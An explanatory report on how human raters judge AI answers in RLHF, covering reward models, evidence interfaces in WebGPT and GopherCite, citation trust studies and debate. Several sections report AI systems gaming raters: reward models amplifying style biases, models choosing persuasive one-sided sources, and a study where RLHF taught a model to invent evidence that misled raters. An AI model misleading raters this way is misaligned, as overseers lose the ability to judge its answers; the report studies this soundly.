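# Showing raters evidence and scoring factual support separately from preference

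## How raters' judgments train AI systems, and what an evidence interface adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. A rater, a person paid to judge AI answers, reads two answers to the same question and says which is better. Developers collect thousands of these judgments and adjust the system to give more answers of the kind raters prefer. But raters often cannot tell whether an answer is true, so they may prefer a false answer that reads well.

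An evidence interface is a rating screen that shows quotations, citations or search results beside each answer. The rater judges whether that evidence supports the answer before choosing which answer is better. OpenAI used one in 2021 for WebGPT, a system that browsed the web to answer questions. DeepMind used a simpler one in 2022 for GopherCite, which attached a quotation to each answer.

Nathan Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI judgments in training the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Even where AI raters make most of the judgments, human judgments matter because developers use them to train and evaluate the AI raters, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind note in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

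### From a rater's choice to a trained system

The rater usually records the verdict on a scale, such as five points from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Some developers use an even number of points to rule out ties. Most of this detail disappears before training. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his book's companion course that almost everyone reduces each comparison to a chosen answer and a rejected one.

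Developers then fit a reward model, which predicts raters' verdicts. They take a language model and give it a small output layer that turns a question and an answer into one number, the reward r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects two rewards to the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2.5 and answer B has a reward of 1.5. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 102.5 and 101.5 would also give 73%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still describes this as the usual form of a reward model.

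Fitting the model means finding rewards that agree with the verdicts. For each comparison, Lambert gives the penalty as −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Training shifts the model's weights to reduce the penalty.

Once fitted, the reward model takes the rater's place and can score millions of answers that no person will read. The simplest way to use it is to generate many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest reward. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) generated up to 64 answers per question. Reinforcement learning instead changes the answering system so that its typical answer earns a higher reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Both methods favour answers with whatever features raise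 the reward.

### One verdict, many possible reasons

Lambert stresses that the answer a rater chooses is often only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. He adds that a single reward has to compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's psychology and the interface the rater used.

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the question "Why does bread go stale, and how do I slow it down?" Answer A reads, "Mostly because the starch recrystallises. The fridge speeds this up, so keep bread at room temperature or freeze it." Answer B opens with a compliment, confidently explains in a paragraph that bread goes stale because its water evaporates, and ends with a numbered list of tips that includes storing the loaf in the fridge. A is correct about the fridge, but a rater who knows no food chemistry may well pick B because it is friendlier,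 has a list, or looks more thorough.

The training data then contain both texts and record that the rater chose B, but not that the rater preferred B for its list and missed the false tip. Similarly, when a rater picks A because it is correct, the recorded choice is equally consistent with a preference for short answers.

More data would not fix this, because style influences raters more often than correctness does. Raters can see length and layout in every pair, but correctness affects their verdict only when they notice it.

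Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for traces of this in 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of two answers used list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for heavy jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The team then rewrote answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and compared people's choices with those of reward models. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. Lists can improve an answer, so the 65.5% doesn't prove that raters erred, and the reward models disagreed with people least on lists. A slight preference in the raters' choices had become much stronger in the models, which disagreed with people most on jargon and vagueness, going against the human majority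 more than half the time.

Confidence is another such feature. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists a reward-model bias toward assertive language, even when the confidence does not reflect correctness.

Developers can try to remove these habits afterward, but doing so can introduce other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Bu and colleagues on two corrections for length, one of which balanced the training data. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on questions where raters preferred the longer answer. An evidence interface is used earlier, to collect better-informed judgments from raters and, in some designs, a second label that covers only facts.

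### The interface and its design choices

In the generic version, the rater reads the question, then an answer, then the evidence attached to that answer. The rater then gives a support rating, which records whether the evidence establishes what the answer says. After doing the same for the other answer, the rater gives a preference rating, which records which answer is better overall. For the bread question, the screen might show a passage on starch saying that cold speeds up staling. The rater would mark B's fridge tip as unsupported before comparing the two answers. The rater might still prefer B overall, but the support rating would record the factual problem.

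Nakano and colleagues gave two reasons to expect better labels when raters judge whether a passage supports a claim instead of whether the claim is true. First, claims can be technical or vague, and judging their truth may take expertise, while judging support mostly takes careful reading. Second, an unambiguous procedure is easier to write for checking support, so raters should agree more often. These are theoretical arguments, and how well they hold up depends on four design choices.

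Evidence interfaces differ in who picks the evidence. In WebGPT and GopherCite, the system being rated supplies its own, which saves the rater a search but gives the system an incentive to quote whatever raters find convincing. The GopherCite paper, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of a study that seems persuasive until one learns that several others failed to replicate it. Jain and colleagues instead had a separate AI fact-checker search the web and select quotations, and they could show or hide the fact-checker's verdict and confidence.

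The amount of text raters judge at once also varies. A claim is a single checkable statement, and a paragraph may contain a dozen. Raters can mark each claim, as in WebGPT, or the whole answer, as in GopherCite. Marking the whole answer is quicker, but the mark doesn't show which claim is wrong or distinguish an answer with one bad claim from an answer with six. Jain and colleagues chose the sentence as their unit, partly because good reference labels were easier to collect for sentences.

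Studies also differ in whether raters look beyond the passages they are shown. Nakano and colleagues did not require independent research, which they thought would be difficult and subjective, while raters in the DeepMind study could search online. A support rating made without searching measures only how well the passages shown support the answer. Searching can bring the rating closer to the truth, but it takes longer and makes the rating depend more on each rater's diligence.

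The last choice is how to use the support rating in training. WebGPT's reward model learned only from the overall verdict, so support ratings could improve training only by influencing that verdict. GopherCite added an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective, that trained its reward model to predict the support rating as well as the preference. The reward model therefore learned directly from the factual judgment, though it still produced a single reward for ranking answers.

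### Supported, plausible and true

Menick and colleagues' instructions to raters define an answer as plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. An answer is supported if the evidence shown is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true, with no extra information. It is true if it describes the world correctly, regardless of the evidence. In practice, some answers meet only one or two of these criteria, as in these examples, all but the last of which are GopherCite's own answers.

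| Question and answer | Evidence | Plausible | Supported | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the ancestors of the domestic goat originate? Western Asia. | A passage on the wild ibex of western Asia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What does drinking Red Bull give you? Wings. | A page reporting the company's slogan | Yes | Yes | No |
| When did the pubs run dry in the poem "9-3"? Saturday 17 March 1977. | Lyrics that contain no date | Yes | No | No (that day was a Thursday) |
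| Why do strawberries have their seeds on the outside? Because they are the only fruit that does. | A page saying just that | No | Yes | Beside the point: it explains nothing |
| Was any US president an AI researcher? No. | No short quotation could settle it | Yes | No | Yes |

The Red Bull answer is the most difficult one for an evidence interface, because raters tick every box on the screen for it. The instructions said that an answer the rater knows to be false is not supported. Raters' comments suggest they saw that such claims were not literally true, but they still marked them as supported. Menick and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the format, which requires the system to quote something. If no web page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, the system has nothing to quote for the true answer. The true answer can have a quotation too if people have written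 to debunk the myth, as they have with the idea that people use only 10% of their brains.

The meaning of "supported" also varies between studies. Nakano and colleagues let common knowledge count as support, so an uncited "Paris is the capital of France" would pass in WebGPT but fail under GopherCite's rule. Jain and colleagues let raters label a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed, or not in need of attribution, but the analysis counted every label except "accurate" as inaccurate. If a rater found no source for a true sentence and marked it "unsupported", the analysis counted that sentence as inaccurate.

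### Measuring how many errors raters catch

To measure how well raters judge claims, researchers need a reference label for each one, a verdict they treat as correct. Jain and colleagues used the majority vote of three raters with special training in fact-checking. Researchers can then compute an error detection rate, the share of false claims that raters mark as false, and a false alarm rate, the share of true claims that raters mark as false. Many papers report only overall accuracy, the share of all claims on which raters match the reference label.

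Overall accuracy can mislead badly when false claims are rare, and in ordinary use they are. Figures that OpenAI published in 2025 with its GPT-5 models put the share of incorrect claims in ChatGPT answers, with web browsing on, at 12.9% for the older GPT-4o, 9.6% for gpt-5-main and 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking. Take 100 claims of which 10 are false, and three imaginary raters:

| Rater | False claims caught (of 10) | True claims marked false (of 90) | Error detection rate | False alarm rate | Overall accuracy |
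|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Lenient | 3 | 3 | 30% | 3% | 90% |
| Strict | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% | 89% |

The rater who approves everything without reading it ties for the highest accuracy, while the strict rater, who catches eight out of ten errors, has the lowest. But 9 of the 17 claims the strict rater marked false were true, and a reward model trained on those marks would learn to penalise some good answers. Judging whether evidence helps therefore requires knowing both how often raters catch errors and how often they mark true claims false.

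The value of an evidence interface depends on how many more errors raters catch and how much extra time, pay and effort the checking requires. Suppose an interface makes the lenient rater judge like the strict one but adds a minute of work per claim. Over the 100 claims above, the rater would catch five more errors in 100 extra minutes, or one per 20 minutes. If only 4.5% of claims were false, as for gpt-5-thinking, each additional error caught would take about 44 minutes, before counting the added false alarms.

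## What people prefer when factual support is not checked first

How much an evidence interface can help depends on how many errors raters miss without one. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* with two groups of crowdworkers. One group scored texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other used a checklist of ten kinds of error, including refusals of reasonable requests, repetition, irrelevance and factual errors, and marked each as present or absent. Nobody could join both groups, so the checklist could not influence the first group's scores. The 900 texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models.

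The team then fitted a regression that predicts a text's overall score from its ten error marks. The weight on each kind of error is the predicted drop in score, in points, when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the request had much smaller weights. Four kinds of error had no weight, but they were also the rarest.

Raters may have given factual errors little weight because they overlooked them, or because they noticed them but cared more about other things. An evidence interface can help only with errors that raters overlook.

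### Confident wording hides errors

A second experiment by the same team suggests that raters overlook most of them. The researchers added hidden instructions that told the models to answer either assertively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and collected 1,500 new answers, including some in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves, as an estimate of the true error rate. These are the shares of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

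| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In ordinary answers, written with no instruction about tone, crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. In assertive answers, they reported less than a tenth as many. Crowdworkers marked more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

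The researchers knew what they were testing. Their 300 answers covered five styles, with roughly 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. That is too few to show that assertive answers contain more errors. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much larger, but it doesn't show what share of errors the crowdworkers caught, because some of their marks may have been false alarms. Each crowd label was also the most common verdict among several raters, so a careful rater who found an error could be outvoted.

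These crowdworkers were told to look for errors and to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they had little time to do so. The study paid £0.60 for each pair of answers checked for errors, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time the rater had to read both answers, judge each for seven kinds of error and do any searching. Raters who gave only overall scores earned £0.30 a pair, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair.

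Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68). Better answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't show that raters rewarded the tone itself. But if raters miss more errors in assertive answers, a reward model trained on their verdicts will get little training signal to penalise confident mistakes.

### Asking about errors separately

Scoring facts separately from preference assumes that raters can judge one without being influenced by the other. Hosking and colleagues tested this with decoys, which were answers a model had written for a different request. The mismatch makes a decoy irrelevant but no less accurate, and raters were told to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in the decoys. They seem to have let a poor opinion of the whole answer affect their other judgments. The same could happen with a support rating, particularly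 if the rater has already decided which answer is better.

Asking raters about errors first may also change their overall verdict. The error raters gave an overall score after finishing the checklist, and for almost every kind of error, their scores tracked the error marks more closely than the other group's scores did. The researchers concluded that the checklist had primed them. That would favour asking about support before preference, which is the usual order in evidence interfaces. However, the error raters had made those marks themselves, and one person's judgments of an answer tend to agree with each other even without priming. A cleaner test would compare both groups' scores with errors marked by a third group.

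### Useful answers with poor citations

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, compared the usefulness of answers with the quality of their citations. They put 1,450 questions to each of four search chatbots in early 2023 and had 34 trained raters judge the answers. The raters first saw each answer with its citations hidden and gave it one score from 1 to 5 for fluency and another for how helpful and informative it was. They then saw the citations and judged whether the cited pages supported each sentence.

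These judgments produce two measures. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, leaving out sentences that need no source, such as questions to the user. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Suppose a chatbot answers the earlier question about stale bread in four sentences:

| Sentence | What the cited pages cover | Sentence supported | Citations that count |
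|---|---|---|---|
| Bread goes stale because its starch recrystallises, and the fridge speeds this up. | One page covers the starch, another covers the fridge | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Freezing slows staling. | One page confirms it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| A bread box keeps a loaf fresh for two weeks. | A shop page lists bread boxes but gives no storage times | No | 0 of 1 |
| Toasting makes stale bread softer inside. | No citation | No | None to count |

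Recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Both citations in the first row count because together they support the whole sentence, although neither does alone. The last sentence lowers recall even though it is true, because a reader has no source to check it against. Unlike WebGPT, Liu and colleagues made no exception for common knowledge, so even "The Pope is Catholic" needed a citation.

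The invented answer is close to the average they found, which was 51.5% recall and 74.5% precision. Raters nevertheless gave the answers an average of 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness. The scores for each system are now of historical interest only:

| System, early 2023 | Usefulness (of 5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
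| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

The correlation between usefulness and precision is −0.96, but it is based on only four system averages, and the usefulness scores span less than a third of a point. The pattern also does not hold for recall. YouChat had by far the lowest recall and the highest usefulness, but among the other three systems usefulness rose with recall. A pattern across systems also does not show that a rater comparing two answers to the same question will pick the one with worse citations.

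Liu and colleagues suspected that copying explained the pattern. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which made its citations accurate but sometimes left the question unanswered. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. The raters were right to find that answer less useful. The averages are better evidence that usefulness scores do little to identify poorly supported answers, since raters gave an average of 4.50 to answers in which nearly half the sentences lacked support.

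Checking the citations took most of the raters' time. The study paid raters $1.00 to judge an answer with citations and $0.38 to judge one without, aiming for about $15 an hour. Raters spent about four minutes on an answer with citations. At the same hourly rate, $0.38 pays for about a minute and a half, so checking the citations added roughly two and a half minutes per answer.

### Citations that support nothing

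Liu's raters scored usefulness without seeing any citations. Visible citations may make an answer more attractive, whether or not they support it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in about 12,000 votes from a public website. Users asked their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous chatbots with web search, and voted for the one they preferred.

The team added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209. If two answers were otherwise equal, a lead of one unit in citations on the study's normalised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. For roughly 800 conversations, an AI model also read the cited pages and labelled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for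 supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with votes almost as strongly as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues describe these results as purely correlational. Answers with many citations may also be longer or draw on more research, and length had an even larger coefficient, 0.334. Users may therefore have liked answers with irrelevant citations for other reasons. Many of the irrelevant citations were also hard to spot, because the page was on a related topic or the claim went slightly beyond what the page said. Still, users didn't penalise such citations much in their votes, as one would expect if they rarely opened them.

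In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) varied citations at random to test whether citations themselves raise trust. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. For part of the group, the citations were taken from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and unrelated ones by about 0.13.

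Participants saw only a bracketed number unless they moved the mouse over it to reveal the web address, which they did for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For the other 90%, they could not tell a random citation from a valid one. Much of the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 may therefore reflect chance differences between the groups rather than people recognizing random citations. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. When people did check a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as others trusted answers with no citations.

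A larger, preregistered experiment found a smaller effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Everyone saw the same text, but only some participants saw links to references. The links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Trust was no lower when the researchers replaced a reference with a broken or invented one. But they replaced only one reference per answer, in seven of the nine answers, so a participant could have opened another link and found nothing wrong.

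In the most recent of these experiments, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, in some cases with source icons or a confidence label below it. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no reliable difference between any two designs in how accurate people thought the answer was. People couldn't click the icons, so the study measured the effect of seeing that sources exist, not of reading them.

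The experiments suggest that citations increase people's trust slightly at most, and largely without being read. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every platform, and users were mostly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot and found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy without making people feel they had to check them. People who are paid to judge answers may check more often, but a rating screen that only displays links doesn't require them to.

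### Overlooking errors or accepting them

A rater may have good reason to prefer the less accurate answer. A clear explanation with one wrong date may help more than a correct answer to a different question, as Bing Chat's answer about evolution shows. The large weight on refusals in Hosking's first experiment also makes sense, since a refusal gives the user nothing. Miroyan and colleagues treat a vote as a sign of what suited the user, who knew best what the question was for, and don't assume that the winning answer was correct. Only about a fifth of the questions in their data were simple requests for facts.

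This argument works only if the rater knows about the error and accepts it. The crowdworkers in Hosking's second experiment faced no such trade-off when they filled in the factual-error box, and they still reported far fewer errors than the researchers did. Warren and colleagues found something similar. Half of their design used wrong answers, including advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Participants rated the wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy and the right ones 3.78.

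The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct. The difference in trust between right and wrong answers rose from less than a tenth of a standard deviation to 1.9 standard deviations. Participants cared a great deal about the errors once they knew of them, so their earlier ratings mostly reflected a failure to notice them.

The errors in that study were serious enough to make the whole answer useless or dangerous, but people might forgive a smaller error, such as a wrong date in a good explanation. Warren's participants were also told whether the chatbot was right or wrong, while raters who use an evidence interface have to work that out for themselves from the passages they are given.

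## WebGPT: rating claims against the references a model collected

OpenAI built WebGPT by training GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, to use a text-only web browser. The system could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote extracts from pages, and the browser saved each quote with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the system wrote an answer from the question and the saved quotes, which raters later saw as the answer's references. About 98% of the questions raters saw came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so a typical answer was a paragraph containing several claims.

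### The comparison task

Nakano and colleagues set out seven steps for comparing two answers:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered. Flagging ends the task.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any reference the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance to the question.
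5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of what they say at each level of support, and coherence.
7. Weigh all of this and choose the more useful answer overall.

Step 3 affects step 4, because only a reliable reference or common knowledge counted as support. Suppose an answer to the earlier question about stale bread recommends the fridge and quotes a lifestyle blog that gives the same advice. The quotation matches the claim, but a rater who distrusts the blog should still mark the claim as unsupported.

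For the overall verdict, the instructions asked raters to use their judgment but gave a rough order of priority. From most to least important, the criteria were unsupported information, whether the answer addressed the core question, additional helpful information, coherence and citation errors, and irrelevant information, which could rank higher in extreme cases. A rater who followed this order strictly would prefer an incomplete but fully supported answer to a complete one with an unsupported claim.

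For most of the project, however, the interface required the full procedure in only 10% of tasks. In the rest, raters had to give only the overall verdict. Towards the end, the team dropped the question flags, which it thought raters were overusing, and required the comparisons of unsupported information and coherence in every task. The paper doesn't report how often raters filled in the optional parts, so many of the verdicts may have come from raters who could see the references but didn't mark any claims.

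### Searching for facts without references

Raters did not normally have to look anything up, but they did when comparing WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Reddit answers rarely cite sources, so raters could have recognised WebGPT's answers by their citations. The researchers therefore removed all citations and references, hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions, and gave them a much shorter set. The contractors judged which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more useful overall. The researchers warned them that answers might contain subtle errors or fabrications, and told them to look up any claim that wasn't obvious to them but not to open links in the answers.

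These raters preferred WebGPT's answers to Reddit's 69% of the time. In a separate evaluation, raters with references and the detailed instructions compared WebGPT's answers with answers people had written using the same browser, and preferred WebGPT's 56% of the time. The researchers considered the second result more meaningful, partly because those raters could check facts against the references. But the gap between 69% and 56% doesn't measure the effect of references, because the competing answers, the raters and the instructions also differed.

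### Agreement, time and the raters' own views

The project collected 21,548 comparisons at an average of about 10 minutes each, or roughly 3,600 hours of work. Raters could skip most steps in most tasks, so the full procedure probably took longer than 10 minutes. Hosking's raters took less than a minute and a half to score a pair of texts that came without references.

Fifty-six contractors did this work and also wrote example answers for WebGPT to imitate. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and the five most active supplied about half of the data. The team paid by the hour, so contractors had no financial reason to rush. The researchers checked new recruits' work by hand during a paid trial of a few hours.

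To monitor quality, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. Raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. A tie set against a preference counted as half an agreement, so people choosing at random would agree about 50% of the time. If every pair had one correct verdict and raters made independent mistakes, 73% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time. But raters may share mistakes, and some pairs may have no correct verdict. The figures also cover only the overall verdict, not how often raters agreed that a particular claim was supported, which is where a clear procedure should help most.

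The team also surveyed contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks, which left out anyone who had quit early. In the vast majority of responses, contractors said they enjoyed the work, found the pay fair and were glad to have done it. A significant minority called the work repetitive. The 41 ratings for each question came from three rounds, one about writing answers and two about comparing them, and some contractors responded more than once. The survey also asked raters whether they had found shortcuts, which might have revealed how carefully they read the references, but the paper publishes only the numerical ratings.

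### What the reward model learned

Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. They used only the overall verdict, merging "much better" with "better" and treating a tie as a 50% chance for each answer.

The researchers also tried an auxiliary loss, training the reward model to predict some of the raters' other judgments. This did not significantly improve its validation accuracy, which is its accuracy in predicting verdicts it has not seen. Teams at DeepMind later had more success with auxiliary losses for GopherCite and for Sparrow, a dialogue system.

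One possible reason for the WebGPT result is missing data, since claim marks were optional in most tasks. Another possible reason is that validation accuracy measures agreement with raters' verdicts, so a reward model that became better at recognising unsupported claims would not score higher on pairs where the raters had overlooked those claims.

Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.8%. Doubling the 16,000 training comparisons again would take about 2,700 hours of rating.

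OpenAI released 19,578 of the comparisons, with each question, both answers, their quotes and the final score. The release doesn't include the claim marks or the trust ratings, so other researchers can't use it to test whether those marks predicted the verdicts or could have improved the reward model.

### Did the references improve the feedback?

Nakano and colleagues list more accurate feedback as a benefit of references, but neither the paper nor its appendices report a test of this. No experiment compared raters who saw references with raters who judged the same answers without them. The team also did not check raters' judgments against ground-truth labels, so we don't know how often raters caught errors or how often they flagged correct claims as wrong.

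The paper contains some evidence that checking facts remained hard. The researchers believed that WebGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3 on the Reddit questions, but they did not test this directly because raters found it difficult to spot subtle hallucinations, which are false statements that look plausible at a glance. GPT-3 supplied no references, so the difficulty may have been mostly with its answers. But WebGPT's hallucinations were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, which are also easy to miss. If a source says that cold speeds up staling in some breads and the answer says it does so in all breads, a rater has to compare the wording closely to notice.

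Later evidence suggests that WebGPT learned to stay close to its references. For *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023), annotators compared answers from three systems with documents WebGPT had collected. They found full support for 95% of WebGPT's sentences, 85% of GPT-3.5's and 61% of those from Alpaca, a small open model. WebGPT's higher score can't be credited to the raters alone, because it had also learned by imitating people who wrote answers from references, and it had chosen the documents itself, while the other two systems were given them.

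An answer can also stay close to its source and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true. One question was whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, and WebGPT's answer was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues cite this as an example of WebGPT relying on unreliable sources.

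### Cherry-picked references

Even reliable sources can mislead if the system chooses which ones the rater sees. If nine of twelve sound studies found no benefit from a supplement, an answer that recommends it and quotes the other three could still pass every step of WebGPT's procedure, because the references are trustworthy and support each claim, and the rater isn't shown the nine missing studies. If raters prefer this answer to a more hesitant one that quotes all twelve, the reward model will learn to favour one-sided selections.

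OpenAI raised this objection itself when it announced WebGPT, writing that citations would eventually not be enough for judging accuracy. A sufficiently capable model, it argued, would choose sources that people find convincing instead of a fair sample. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question.

Their own test of that habit was small and gave mixed results. For each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, they wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often. But the wording had no clear effect on whether WebGPT's answers endorsed the false belief, and more answers rejected such beliefs than endorsed them. Even a clear effect would not have shown that WebGPT had learned what persuades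 raters, because a search for a loaded phrase tends to return pages that share its assumption.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice, using a reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but raters became much worse at judging whether its answers were right. They caught 59% of its wrong answers before training and only 35% afterwards. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, and it sometimes picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer.

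Those raters had the full passage, but only three minutes to check an answer against several thousand words. WebGPT's raters had more time but saw only the extracts that WebGPT had quoted. Wen and colleagues identified the cherry-picking by reading examples, so their study doesn't show how much of the decline was due to cherry-picking. When they rewarded the model for correct answers instead, it misled raters far less often, which suggests that the human judgments behind the original reward caused the problem.

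A one-sided selection can also arise without any pressure to persuade. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI search agents 200 research questions, each with a fixed pool of about 16 studies. They scored every study from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported and how strongly. Changing only whether the search results listed the supporting or the opposing studies first shifted the average score of the studies an agent read by 0.24. A report based on either set of studies read could cite every study correctly. Xiao and colleagues can estimate and partly correct the imbalance, but their method requires the full pool of documents and a record of how likely the agent was to open each one, neither of which is available to a rater looking at an answer and its references.

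Commercial research tools also give one-sided answers. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested several of them on two-sided questions and classed 54.7% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode as one-sided, compared with 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. Some of these questions may deserve a one-sided answer, but a support rating would not help a rater tell which ones do.

### Debate as a remedy

OpenAI hoped to address cherry-picking with debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. Applying debate to WebGPT would mean training models to find evidence both for and against a claim. In the supplement example, the opposing system would win by producing the nine missing studies. The rater would have to weigh two sets of evidence instead of guessing what the first system had left out.

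In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this with 68 people and 121 claims about COVID-19. Participants first judged whether a claim was true. They then questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser that argued for one side, and judged the claim again. All the AI systems cited sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

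The single adviser resembles WebGPT in that one system selects all the evidence. When the adviser argued for the wrong side, only 49.3% of people who had started with the correct answer kept it. But the researchers assigned it the wrong side half the time, so it misled people far more often than an ordinary chatbot would. The experiment therefore probably overstates the advantage of debate over a typical answer with references.

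Debate also takes time. Each session lasted about 11 minutes and settled one claim, while WebGPT's raters compared two whole answers in about 10 minutes. Debating a dozen claims from one answer separately would take more than two hours.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger gain but a lower final accuracy. Their participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, and about half started with a false belief about it. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no gain. Many people still chose the wrong statement after reading both sides, and guessing would have given 50% accuracy. AI judges, which developers could use to save time, did not benefit consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet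 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Debaters can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a persuasive device such as extra length, professional jargon or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, averaged over debates where it was right and debates where it was wrong. The team kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less vulnerable. The study also did not include people who heard from only one side, who might have been even easier to sway.

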